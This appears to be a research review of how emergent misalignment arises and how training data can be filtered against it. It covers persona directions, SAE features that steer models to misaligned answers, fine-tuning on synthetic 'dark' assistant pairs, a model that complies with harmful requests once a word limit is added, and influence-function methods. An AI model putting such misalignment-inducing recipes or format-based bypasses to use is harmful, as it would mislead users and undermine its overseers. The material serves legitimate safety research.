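Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, goes further by holding the text constant. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated each response once, under a neutral prompt. It then processed the same tokens twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words, length and tone are identical, so any difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains, including code, and extracted a small set of directions that the domains share. Similar contrasts for style and topic gave two more sets of directions for comparison.

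Overlap between two such sets runs from 0 to 1. The persona directions overlapped with the style directions by 0.182 and with the topic directions by 0.097, so about 82% of the persona set lies outside style and about 90% outside topic. This is the best evidence so far that a model represents something like character separately from style, although the overlap with style is still more than a hundred times the roughly 0.0016 expected by chance. The directions also affect training. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. These results all come from one model, with a more careful contrast than the standard method uses.

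Style can decide how documents rank even when it makes up only 18% of a trait direction, because a component's contribution to the spread of scores depends on both its weight in the direction and how much the documents vary in it. Suppose the squared weights are 0.82 for the trait and 0.18 for style, and the variance of style across the corpus is ten times that of the trait. This could well happen when few documents are malicious, since every document has some style. If the two vary independently, the trait contributes 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 to the variance of the scores and style contributes 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, which is more than two thirds of the total.

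## What do the highest-scoring examples contain, and do they teach the trait?

To learn what a filter removes, one can rank a large collection of text by the filter's score and read the top examples. Training a model on those examples, or on everything else, can then test whether they matter. Two groups did both in 2026. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by SAE features and fine-tuned models on some of the high-scoring documents. Xiao and Aranguri of Goodfire ranked 378,000 preference pairs by their similarity to a difference-of-means direction and retrained a model without the highest-ranked pairs.

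### Features that make a model misaligned

Vetter and colleagues first needed to find features that cause misalignment rather than merely accompany it. They gave the same 44 prompts to their bad-advice models and to versions fine-tuned on good advice, then measured how much more active each SAE feature was in the bad-advice models. Comparing against good-advice models cancels out the effects of simply training on medical or legal text.

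Most of the features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment. Many detected particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers therefore used automatically generated descriptions to pick 126 features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned manipulation, harmful content, sarcasm or *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to break its rules).

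Steering well-behaved models with these features produced misaligned answers for 25 of the 126 features, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" persona. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. As a control, steering with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those with large increases, had almost no effect.

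Several of the 25 features correspond to styles of writing. Steering Gemma 3 with a feature for an informal, expressive register made 12% of its answers misaligned. The share was 15% for an emphatic-framing feature in Gemma 2 and 25% for a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to over-the-top, propagandistic praise. Amplifying a style inside a model can therefore make its answers worse, so a document flagged for sarcasm or bombast isn't necessarily a false alarm. Vetter and colleagues also tested whether *training* on such documents has the same effect.

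### A million web documents, ranked

The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models, as a stand-in. They scored each document by the average activation of one feature over all its tokens, with nothing subtracted. Ranking the corpus by 23 features took up to eight days of computing for the largest model. They then looked at the top 1,000 documents for each feature.

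Most of the top documents were blogs and opinion posts about politics or moral controversies, or descriptions of fictional characters. Villains were common, both in fiction or role-play with a menacing central character and on fandom pages describing such characters. Another large group dealt with coercion and submission, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes that framed the harm as self-defence. The top documents for the sarcasm features covered all sorts of subjects and had only irony and mockery in common, and for some features no single topic made up more than 10% of the top documents.

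Few adult pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly. Some, such as coercive role-play, matched the feature's theme. Others activated it because of the urgent "act now" language of adult advertising, which has little to do with malice.

The accounts of abuse are the clearest case of a score that depends on the subject rather than the writer's attitude to it. Vetter and colleagues drew this distinction at a later step, when they had a language model rate documents for misalignment from 0 to 10 and gave it sample ratings. In those samples, a survivor looking back on an abusive relationship gets a 2, a list of warning signs gets a 0, and a neutral narration of a man making his partner doubt her own mind gets a 6. SAE features score text without such instructions, and one of the Llama features responds, according to its description, to language about gaslighting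 and relationship abuse, which could cover all three texts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had seen something similar in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment. On web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Their examples include captured German airmen joking about the buildings they had shot at, a mock-patriotic history of Texas, and a news report quoting sexist remarks collected for an award that shames the people who made them. A filter on this feature would probably drop all three pages.

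These lists show what the features respond to, but they are a poor guide to what a filter would remove from a real corpus, because Vetter and colleagues sampled about 42,000 documents from each of 24 topics. A topic that is rare on the web therefore had as many chances to reach the top as a common one.

### Training on what came top

As a first check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the raw top 1,000 documents for each of its features, each preceded by a generic user prompt. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in 8 the increase was among the model's 200 largest. So training on these documents tends to move the model along the direction used to select them.

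The harder test was whether its behaviour would follow. For this they chose three features, one each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. The procedure had several steps:

1. Take the 50,000 highest-scoring documents, which is 5% of the corpus.
2. Discard web debris, and have a language model rate the rest for quality and misalignment.
3. Have a model write, for each document, a user question that the document could plausibly answer.
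4. Have GPT-4o-mini rate each question and document as an assistant's exchange, and keep the best 1,000.

They then made two training sets from the same documents. For the *reformatted* set, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, bylines and share buttons, under instructions to preserve the content, tone and meaning. For the *synthetic* set, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer in the document's tone, without warnings or disclaimers. As a baseline, they repeated both experiments with random documents from the corpus.

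The table shows results for 1,000 examples at the higher of the two learning rates that all conditions share (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). Incoherent answers never count as misaligned, so the last column shows misaligned answers as a share of coherent ones.

| Model | Training text | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
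| Gemma 3 27B | Top documents, reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| | Random documents | 1.67% | 37.08% | 2.7% |
| | Synthetic, from top documents | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |
| | Synthetic, from random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top documents, reformatted | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| | Random documents | 3.75% | 66.25% | 11.1% |
| | Synthetic, from top documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |
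| | Synthetic, from random documents | 3.75% | 9.17% | 4.1% |

Gemma 3's 4.58% is the highest misalignment rate that any reformatted human text produced, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. For Llama, 1.25% of answers were misaligned and 83% were incoherent. The synthetic pairs produced more misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. Pairs made from Gemma 3's top documents also misaligned Gemma 2, which reached its highest rate, 10.83%, when trained on them at an intermediate learning rate.

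Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents do not reliably induce emergent misalignment, while model-written pairs based on the same content do. The evidence for the effect of model-written pairs is strong, at least for Gemma 3. The claim about human-written documents is harder to assess because training on them damaged the models so badly. On Gemma 2, coherent answers were misaligned slightly more often after training on human text than on synthetic pairs, whether the documents were top-ranked or randomly drawn. However, these coherent answers are an odd sample because they come from a model that rambles most of the time.

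The lower learning rate does less damage, but at that rate the two kinds of text produce similar results. Gemma 3 gave 2.50% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 reformatted documents and 2.08% after 1,000 synthetic pairs. The safest reading is that fine-tuning on high-scoring web text does not produce a coherent, misaligned assistant, though the text may carry some of the trait.

The most malicious documents may have been excluded before training, because the final rating used to select documents was higher for texts that sound like a helpful assistant, and its lowest grade covered "controversial" answers. This would have affected both training sets equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

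### Content, format and phrasing

The random baseline separates the effect of the documents' content from the effect of the synthetic rewriting. On Gemma 3, synthetic pairs from random pages gave 3.96%, and pairs from top-ranked pages gave 10.42%. If we attribute the first figure to the rewriting, the choice of documents accounts for the remaining 6.46 points, or 62% of the total. On Gemma 2, the same subtraction leaves 2.5 points out of 6.25, or 40%. Vetter and colleagues' conclusion that content contributes the larger share therefore fits Gemma 3 better than Gemma 2.

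With results pooled across both models and both learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high after fine-tuning on top-ranked documents as after fine-tuning on random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant by itself. The answers also aren't independent, since each condition rests on one fine-tuned model answering the same eight questions many times. Another training run could give a noticeably different rate.

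So content matters, but the same content had much less effect in its original form. Vetter and colleagues suggest two explanations, the question-and-answer format and the phrasing of model-written text, but don't choose between them. The format alone can't be the whole explanation, because the reformatted documents also came with matching questions. But an old blog post paired with an invented question still reads like a blog post, whereas in the synthetic pairs someone asks for advice and the assistant gives a dark answer. This fits their suggestion that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. If so, a story about a villain would teach the model little about how the assistant behaves.

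Phrasing probably matters for a more mundane reason too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human writing, including code with security holes and wrong answers to maths problems. Misalignment rose only with incoherence, and stayed below 1% on every dataset once they excluded models that were too incoherent. Flawed datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than sound ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o made minimal edits, many of them hard to spot at a glance, to the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell.

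So a model's phrasing seems to make text easier to train on without damaging the model, perhaps because it resembles what the model would write anyway. The phrasing does not itself teach misalignment, but if the content is harmful, as in the synthetic pairs, the model can learn the harm and remain coherent. This explanation combines two studies of different models, and neither tested it directly. One test would be to have people write malicious answers to users' questions, and Vetter and colleagues propose something similar.

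Human text may still teach traits through *continual pretraining*, which trains a finished model further on plain text, with no questions or answers. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers did this with Twitter/X posts chosen for being short and highly popular, and the models then showed "dark" personality traits. The researchers didn't use activations to choose the posts, so the study doesn't test trait projections. But its result does count against a general claim that human writing can't shift a model's character.

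Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources for the most direct test, which would be to add or remove the top-ranked documents during pretraining. The closest substitute is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which varied the text about AI in the pretraining data and found that this changed how the models behaved before any harmful fine-tuning. But all four models, including the one with filtered pretraining data, still became emergently misaligned when fine-tuned on each of three narrow datasets. The study selected text by subject rather than by SAE features, so we don't know whether removing villains and sarcasm from a corpus would have a larger effect.

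Even in data known to cause misalignment, the examples that look most harmful are not necessarily the most influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ranked examples of bad career advice by influence, using a gradient-based method that involves no trait direction. Removing the top fifth lowered misalignment from about 45% to 40%, while removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential advice tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the researchers could not convincingly explain why it was influential.

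### Ranking pairs of answers

The other study examined a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Xiao and Aranguri compared the published versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from before and after DPO. They noticed that the later version complies with certain harmful requests if they come with a formatting instruction. Both versions refused every time when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of its answers. The developers had not planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than a dataset with bad advice added on purpose.

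To build a direction for this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 answers from each version, with and without formatting instructions, and kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the later version with the instruction. They then averaged the difference vectors from these requests to get the direction. When they steered the earlier version with this direction, it gave harmful answers if a formatting instruction was present and almost none otherwise, so the direction is fairly specific to the behaviour.

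They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs used for DPO by cosine similarity with this direction. The requests at the two ends of the ranking are very similar. Of the top five, one is for crude comedy about a real athlete, three are for sexual or voyeuristic fiction about invented characters, and one is for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In all five, the accepted answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

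The bottom five pairs include requests for sexual fiction, a flirtatious role-play and an elaborate insult, but in these pairs the accepted answer refuses and the rejected one complies. Some of these refusals are hard to defend. In one pair, the accepted answer declines to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

The direction therefore measures compliance versus refusal much more than harm. A mocking poem is unkind, but much less harmful than spreading false information about a competitor. Ten examples are a tiny sample, and the pair ranked 30,000th may not resemble the first. But they suggest that the filter removes examples that teach compliance with edgy requests in general, only some of which are dangerous.

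### Retraining without the top pairs

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the DPO stage with altered data and tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real users' conversations. Dropping the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation-based scores, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%. This worked better than removing 30,000 pairs at random, by a gradient-based ranking, or by GPT-5-mini's rating of how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one.

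At the smallest removal size, however, the LLM judge and the gradient method both did better than the direction. The direction's highest similarity scores were worse at identifying the most influential pairs, and its advantage appeared only further down the list. This is a problem for anyone who assesses a filter by reading its top few examples.

Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 78%. Many of the original labels look wrong from a safety point of view. The dataset's makers had several models answer each prompt, used GPT-4o to pick the best answer by a rubric, and drew the rejected answer at random from the rest. A grader that rewards following instructions could easily rate a compliant answer above a refusal. But swapping the labels is weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour than dropping the pairs, because it adds as many as 30,000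 examples that favour refusal. These would probably make a model more cautious even if the original pairs had done no harm.

The largest cut, 84%, came from filtering by which model wrote the answers. For each of the twenty models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its accepted answers fell in the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair that involved any of the four models with the highest shares. If all twenty contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, more than four times as much as the filter that dropped 30,000 pairs, so the percentage cuts from the two filters aren't directly comparable. Each ranking method also identified a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant that compares a pair with each of the 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

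Dropping pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. The appendix shows that both made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests, although the main text describes filtering as harmless in this respect too. A small rise in refusals would be expected, because the filter removes pairs that reward compliance with edgy requests but keeps the pairs that reward refusing to review a children's programme.

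Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the direction, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the LLM judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, in which GPT-5-mini scored 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests, two versions of the model, with and without formatting, 100 answers each). That is about four times as many answers as the judge read to rank the whole dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge did not need them. The direction is cheap for a team that already has examples of the behaviour or wants to score several datasets for it.

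### One document or two answers

One ranking returned villains and blogs, while the other found pairs whose removal changed the model. This may be partly because the two scores subtract different things, but that is an inference, since neither study compared the two kinds of score.

In the earlier worked example, subtracting the score of a second answer to the same prompt nearly eliminated the thriller's high score. A preference pair is scored the same way, by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, so the effect of a genre they share cancels out. A single web document is scored without a baseline, so its genre still affects the score.

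The two ends of Goodfire's ranking fit this account. Requests for crude comedy and sexual fiction appear at both ends, whereas a score that followed topic would have grouped them together. The examples at the two ends differ in which answer complied with the request.

But comparing the two answers in a pair cancels only what they share, and a refusal shares little with a story. All five top pairs set a compliant answer against a refusal. That did little harm here because Xiao and Aranguri were looking for compliance. With a direction for malice, such pairs could push harmless fiction to the top again. Differences in length and layout don't cancel either. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped test prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their difference vectors, some groups reflected formatting changes and wordier greetings.

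Other evidence on subtraction is mixed. Kowal and colleagues found that the projection difference, which subtracts the model's own answer, could pick out harmful examples among arithmetic mistakes where the vector filter failed. But the vector filter, which subtracts nothing, gave the best overall results of the methods they compared on ordinary human-written conversations.

The two main studies also tested different things. Vetter and colleagues trained on high-scoring documents alone, which shows whether those documents are enough to produce the trait. Xiao and Aranguri removed high-scoring pairs from a large dataset, which shows whether training on the rest produces less of the behaviour. Removing documents that don't produce the trait on their own could still reduce the behaviour if they strengthen a trait that other data introduce.

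How well filtering works may depend as much on the target behaviour as on the score. Rosser and Lee tried activation-based methods inspired by Goodfire's on ordinary fine-tuning data, and for most behaviours these did no better than random removal. The exception was refusal, which Xiao and Aranguri's direction also largely measures.

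## Is a high projection evidence that an example influences training?

An example influences training if the model would turn out differently without it. A trait projection doesn't measure this directly, because developers compute it before fine-tuning, from activations alone, without calculating how the example would change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kowal and colleagues still derive it from influence functions, the standard mathematical tool for estimating such influence, but some steps in the derivation are much better justified than others.

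### What influence functions estimate

The surest way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. With a million examples, that means a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They work out how far the parameters would move if one example counted slightly more, and how that movement would change a behaviour of interest:

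$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\,\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

θ̂ is the trained model's parameters and *z* is the training example. *L*(*z*, θ̂) is the example's loss, which is high when the model assigns the training response a low probability. φ is a number that describes the behaviour, such as the model's loss on one particular harmful answer. The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss, or how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

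The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss measures the example's pull on each parameter. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* converts these pulls into parameter changes, which are smaller for parameters that the rest of the data constrain more tightly. The gradient of φ then converts the parameter changes into a change in behaviour. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

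Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and training sets it to the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so θ̂ = 4. This value minimises the average of the loss ½(θ − z)² over the five numbers z. For the number 10, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature is 1, so giving that number more weight raises θ at a rate of 6 per unit of weight. Removing the 10 takes away its weight of 1/5, so θ should change by about −6/5 = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the other four numbers average 2.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it gets better with more data because each example matters less.

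Language models fit the theory less well. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks to convergence, that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. The formula also describes one example at a time, but a filter removes thousands, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Influence functions are therefore approximations themselves, and confirming a ranking requires retraining.

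### From influence to a dot product

Researchers usually take φ to be the loss on one test answer, which ties the estimate to that answer's exact words. But a developer who wants less sycophancy doesn't care about one particular flattering sentence. Kowal and colleagues therefore propose *Concept Influence*, in which φ is the projection of a test answer's activation onto a trait direction:

$$\mathcal{I}_{v}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}\mathbf a(x_{\text{test}})\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

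A high value means that more weight on *z* would push the test input's activation further along the trait direction. The paper leaves out the minus sign from this formula onwards. Without it, the formula would rank the examples in reverse, but dropping the top-ranked examples reduced the trait in the paper's experiments, so the omission is probably a notation error.

Four simplifications lead from here to the vector filter. In the table, **g** is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, which describes how the loss would change if one edited the activation directly. *M* is a matrix that describes how a parameter change caused by the training input affects the activation for the test input.

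| Step | Resulting score | What the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Replace *H* with the identity matrix | $-\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top} M\,\mathbf g$ | Curvature of the loss |
| Replace *M* with the identity matrix | $-\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}\mathbf g$ | The way parameters link one input to another |
| Replace −**g** with a difference of activations | $\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}[\mathbf a(x,y)-\mathbf a(x,y')]$ | The training loss |
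| Leave out the second activation | $\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}\mathbf a(x,y)$ | The model's own response |

The third row is the projection difference and the fourth is the vector filter.

An influence estimate that ignores curvature treats every parameter as equally free to move. How much this reduces accuracy seems to depend on the task. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical construction, and checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The method that ignores curvature was consistently the weakest. But when Paulo and colleagues filtered bad advice, ignoring curvature was only slightly worse than estimating it, so it may reduce accuracy only a little for misalignment.

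Dropping *M* is more drastic. In the simplest model, a single layer that multiplies the input by a matrix of parameters, *M* is the dot product of the training input and the test input, times the identity matrix. Replacing *M* with the identity treats every pair of inputs as equally similar. Examples A (the dangerous dose) and C (the blunt but correct verdict on a business plan) tied with a projection difference of 1.2. If the test question is about medicine, its dot product with the input might be 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C. If the difference is a fair substitute for −**g**, the influence is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for A and 0.12 for C. A test question about business would reverse the order. The simplified score is 1.2 for both examples, whatever the test question.

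Omitting *M* is a serious problem when the concern is emergent misalignment because, without curvature, *M* is the only part of the formula that describes how training on one input affects behaviour on another.

*M* also depends on which parameters developers train. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. Nadaf reports a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. LoRA moved the model's activations towards a misaligned persona. The shift aligned less with the persona direction as the rank of the added matrices rose, and its sign reversed when they trained all the parameters on the same data. The projection score is the same in every case because it depends only on the data and the starting model, so developers can't use it to predict which way the model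 will move.

### Replacing a gradient with a difference

The third step is the least secure because it relies on a heuristic. Kowal and colleagues argue that a large gradient corresponds to a large difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response. They write this as a proportionality but don't derive it.

The step would be exact for a different kind of training. If the loss were half the squared distance between the model's activation and the training response's activation, −**g** would equal the difference between the two. Language models, however, learn to predict tokens, and their loss depends on probabilities. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the model gives the correct one probability *p*. If the activation feeds directly into the model's output layer,

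$$-\mathbf g = (1-p)\,(\mathbf w_{\text{correct}}-\mathbf w_{\text{other}})$$

where each **w** is the list of weights with which the output layer scores that token. The gradient depends on how surprised the model is. At *p* = 0.1 it is nine times as large as at *p* = 0.9, and it vanishes as *p* approaches 1. A difference of activations contains no such factor.

An example can therefore influence training less than its high projection difference suggests. For the cautious model from earlier, which refuses to write a kidnapper's threats, a training response that consists of threats has a projection difference of 1.6. This figure doesn't depend on how well the model predicts each sentence. But after the first few lines, the model probably predicts more threats, so most of the gradient comes from the opening. The difference can also be large by chance. If a model complies with such requests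 nine times in ten but the one response used as a baseline happens to be a refusal, the difference is large even though training would change the model little.

Leaving out the surprise factor may have an accidental benefit. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the factor (1 − *p*) also appears in full-sized language models, where it gives little weight to tokens that state a fact if the model already predicts them confidently. They removed the factor from several gradient-based methods and tested the change on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. For one method, TRAK, accuracy on the traced facts fell by 40% with the factor removed, compared with 8% before, so the new ranking was much better at finding the documents that affected accuracy. This shows that a score can depart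 from the true gradient and predict the effects of training better, though it doesn't justify replacing a gradient with a difference of activations.

A compromise is to combine activations with gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents each example by the activation at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely these match those of a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model. In three models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with a small set of harmful examples, the area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.997 and 1.000, where 1 means that every harmful example ranks above every ordinary one. Standard influence functions scored between 0.086 and 0.222.

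The gradient may not explain the whole result. Half of each description is the activation for the prompt, which could separate harmful requests from everyday instructions by their subject. The test also measures how well a method recognizes harmful examples, which is easier than estimating how much each one changed the model.

### What retraining showed

Kowal and colleagues tested the simplified scores by retraining, which matters more than the gaps in the derivation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or wrong answers to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They ranked and filtered the examples with influence functions, Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter, using persona vectors for "evil" and sycophancy.

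For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Both projections beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference did better but was less reliable than the influence-based methods. Projections compared more favorably for sycophancy and in Llama. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets. For both traits in Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction.

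The printed examples suggest why arithmetic is hard for the vector filter. In the opinions data, a bad answer cites "leaked documents" about a German plan to dominate Europe, while the benign answer explains that there are several legitimate views. A direction for "evil" could easily separate the two. In the arithmetic example, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, but the bad answer gives 96 for May and a total of 144. Its tone is as calm and helpful as the correct answer's. The filter therefore failed on the text that looks most innocent, even though projections were supposed to help with such text.

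In a summary on their institute's website, Kowal and colleagues recommend projections when the training data and the behaviour of interest belong to similar domains, and gradient-based methods when they don't. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to emergent misalignment, where the developer doesn't know in advance that arithmetic data will affect anything besides arithmetic.

Projections still take far less computation. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions, and it needs the same computationally intensive preparation of the inverse Hessian. In these experiments, the gradient-based methods also needed a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data, because the test answers came from that model.

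All four methods can find influential examples, but they don't find the same ones. Kowal and colleagues found that scores from the three methods that use a trait direction correlated more strongly with one another than the two projections' scores did with those from ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients, yet the correlation between their scores was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three datasets and lower on medical advice. So the ranking depends a good deal on whether the target is a trait direction or the loss on an answer, even when the rest of the formula stays the same.

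Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found similar disagreement across 12 methods, seven models and five tasks. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Between gradient-based and activation-based methods, average accuracy was at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they conclude that neither family is a reliable substitute for the other. Their activation-based methods compared whole documents with a test example and did not use a trait direction. The low agreement also doesn't show which family is right.

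### Keeping the safest 5%

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. They used the English part to teach a base model to follow instructions. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised the judge's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The vector filter, which uses the crudest of the four scores, gave the best result. With the safest 5% of the data, the model still scored 67 on the conversation test, and its "evil" score was 0.8.

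This is the most encouraging result for projections so far, because nobody planted the harmful text. But even training on the full dataset moved the "evil" score by less than two points out of 100, and a model trained on a twentieth of the data may stay closer to its starting score of 0.5 whichever examples remain. Comparing the vector filter with other methods at the same fraction is more informative, and it did slightly better than they did.

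The filter may also have achieved its capability score of 67 partly by selecting a style that developers want. Texts at the far low end of an "evil" direction resemble the responses used to define that end, which are thoughtful answers from a well-behaved assistant. Such texts are good material for teaching a model to follow instructions. The filter kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of texts, so we can infer little from this result about what a lighter filter, which drops only the highest-scoring few percent, would remove.

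### Is slavery a trait or a topic?

To see what made examples influential, Kowal and colleagues grouped the opinions dataset by SAE features and added up the influence of the examples in each group. The test answer was a fine-tuned Qwen model's response to a question about getting revenge. The model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions ranked features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. Concept Influence ranked features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society highest, and its top feature was labelled "assertions related to historical contexts of slavery and race relations".

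They read this as a success, because the second list looks closer to "evil" than tax relief does. They also report that the top feature's influence was nearly 2,000 times that of the top feature for ordinary influence functions. But that ratio compares a change in a projection with a change in a loss, which have different units, so it isn't evidence of relevance. The history of slavery is also a subject, so a racist tirade and an honest account of the Atlantic slave trade could both activate the feature.

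In this dataset, subject and trait happen to coincide. In most of the benign answers, the assistant declines to take sides, so firm assertions about race come almost entirely from the bad half. A filter that drops every example with this feature would look precise here. When the researchers filtered by whole features, Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than ordinary influence functions did. But an essay that firmly condemns slavery would also contain assertions about it, and the data include few if any such essays. In a general corpus, the same filter could remove school textbooks and the memoirs of formerly enslaved people along with the propaganda.

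This example concerns Concept Influence, which uses real gradients, so estimating influence more carefully doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If racist opinions make a model worse, features that accompany them will score highly too, and we can't tell from the score alone which feature is the cause.

### Surface matches in influence methods

Researchers have known for years that influence methods tend to return text that merely resembles the test answer, and Kowal and colleagues summarise the older evidence. In 2020, Han and colleagues found that the most influential examples often share many words with the test input. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues showed that BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words, could match or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact. In image models, highly influential examples were often outliers rather than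 typical cases.

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test the problem more directly. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked all of them by similarity to other known unsafe examples. A second version added safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless conversations. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.01 for a random ranking. LESS is a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data, and WildGuard is a safety classifier that reads the text. The first three rows use Llama-3.1-8B.

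| Score | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Activation similarity's score fell from nearly perfect to well below the text classifier's. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to similar style, but a refusal also shares its subject with the request it refuses. A filter with this weakness would delete the examples that teach a model to refuse. This should be less of a problem for persona vectors, because an "evil" direction probably points away from refusals. The benchmark's activation score lacks this protection because it involves no contrast between groups.

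Word overlap can also distort comparisons based on activations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts sharing many words can have similar activations even when their meanings differ. This error peaks in the middle layers, which is about where researchers often take trait directions.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they know where each fact came from. They fine-tuned a model on invented functions, such as one that always returns the same made-up value, and then asked for a function's output in a format that no document about it had used. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Adding irrelevant documents in the question's format reduced that figure to almost zero. Keyword search performed well in every setting because each function has a distinctive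 name, while similarity between final-layer activations performed poorly.

They trace much of the failure to averaging, because only a few tokens in a document state the fact and the others dilute their signal. In one setting with misleading documents, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Scoring each document by its ten strongest tokens and removing the surprise factor described above raised this to 100%.

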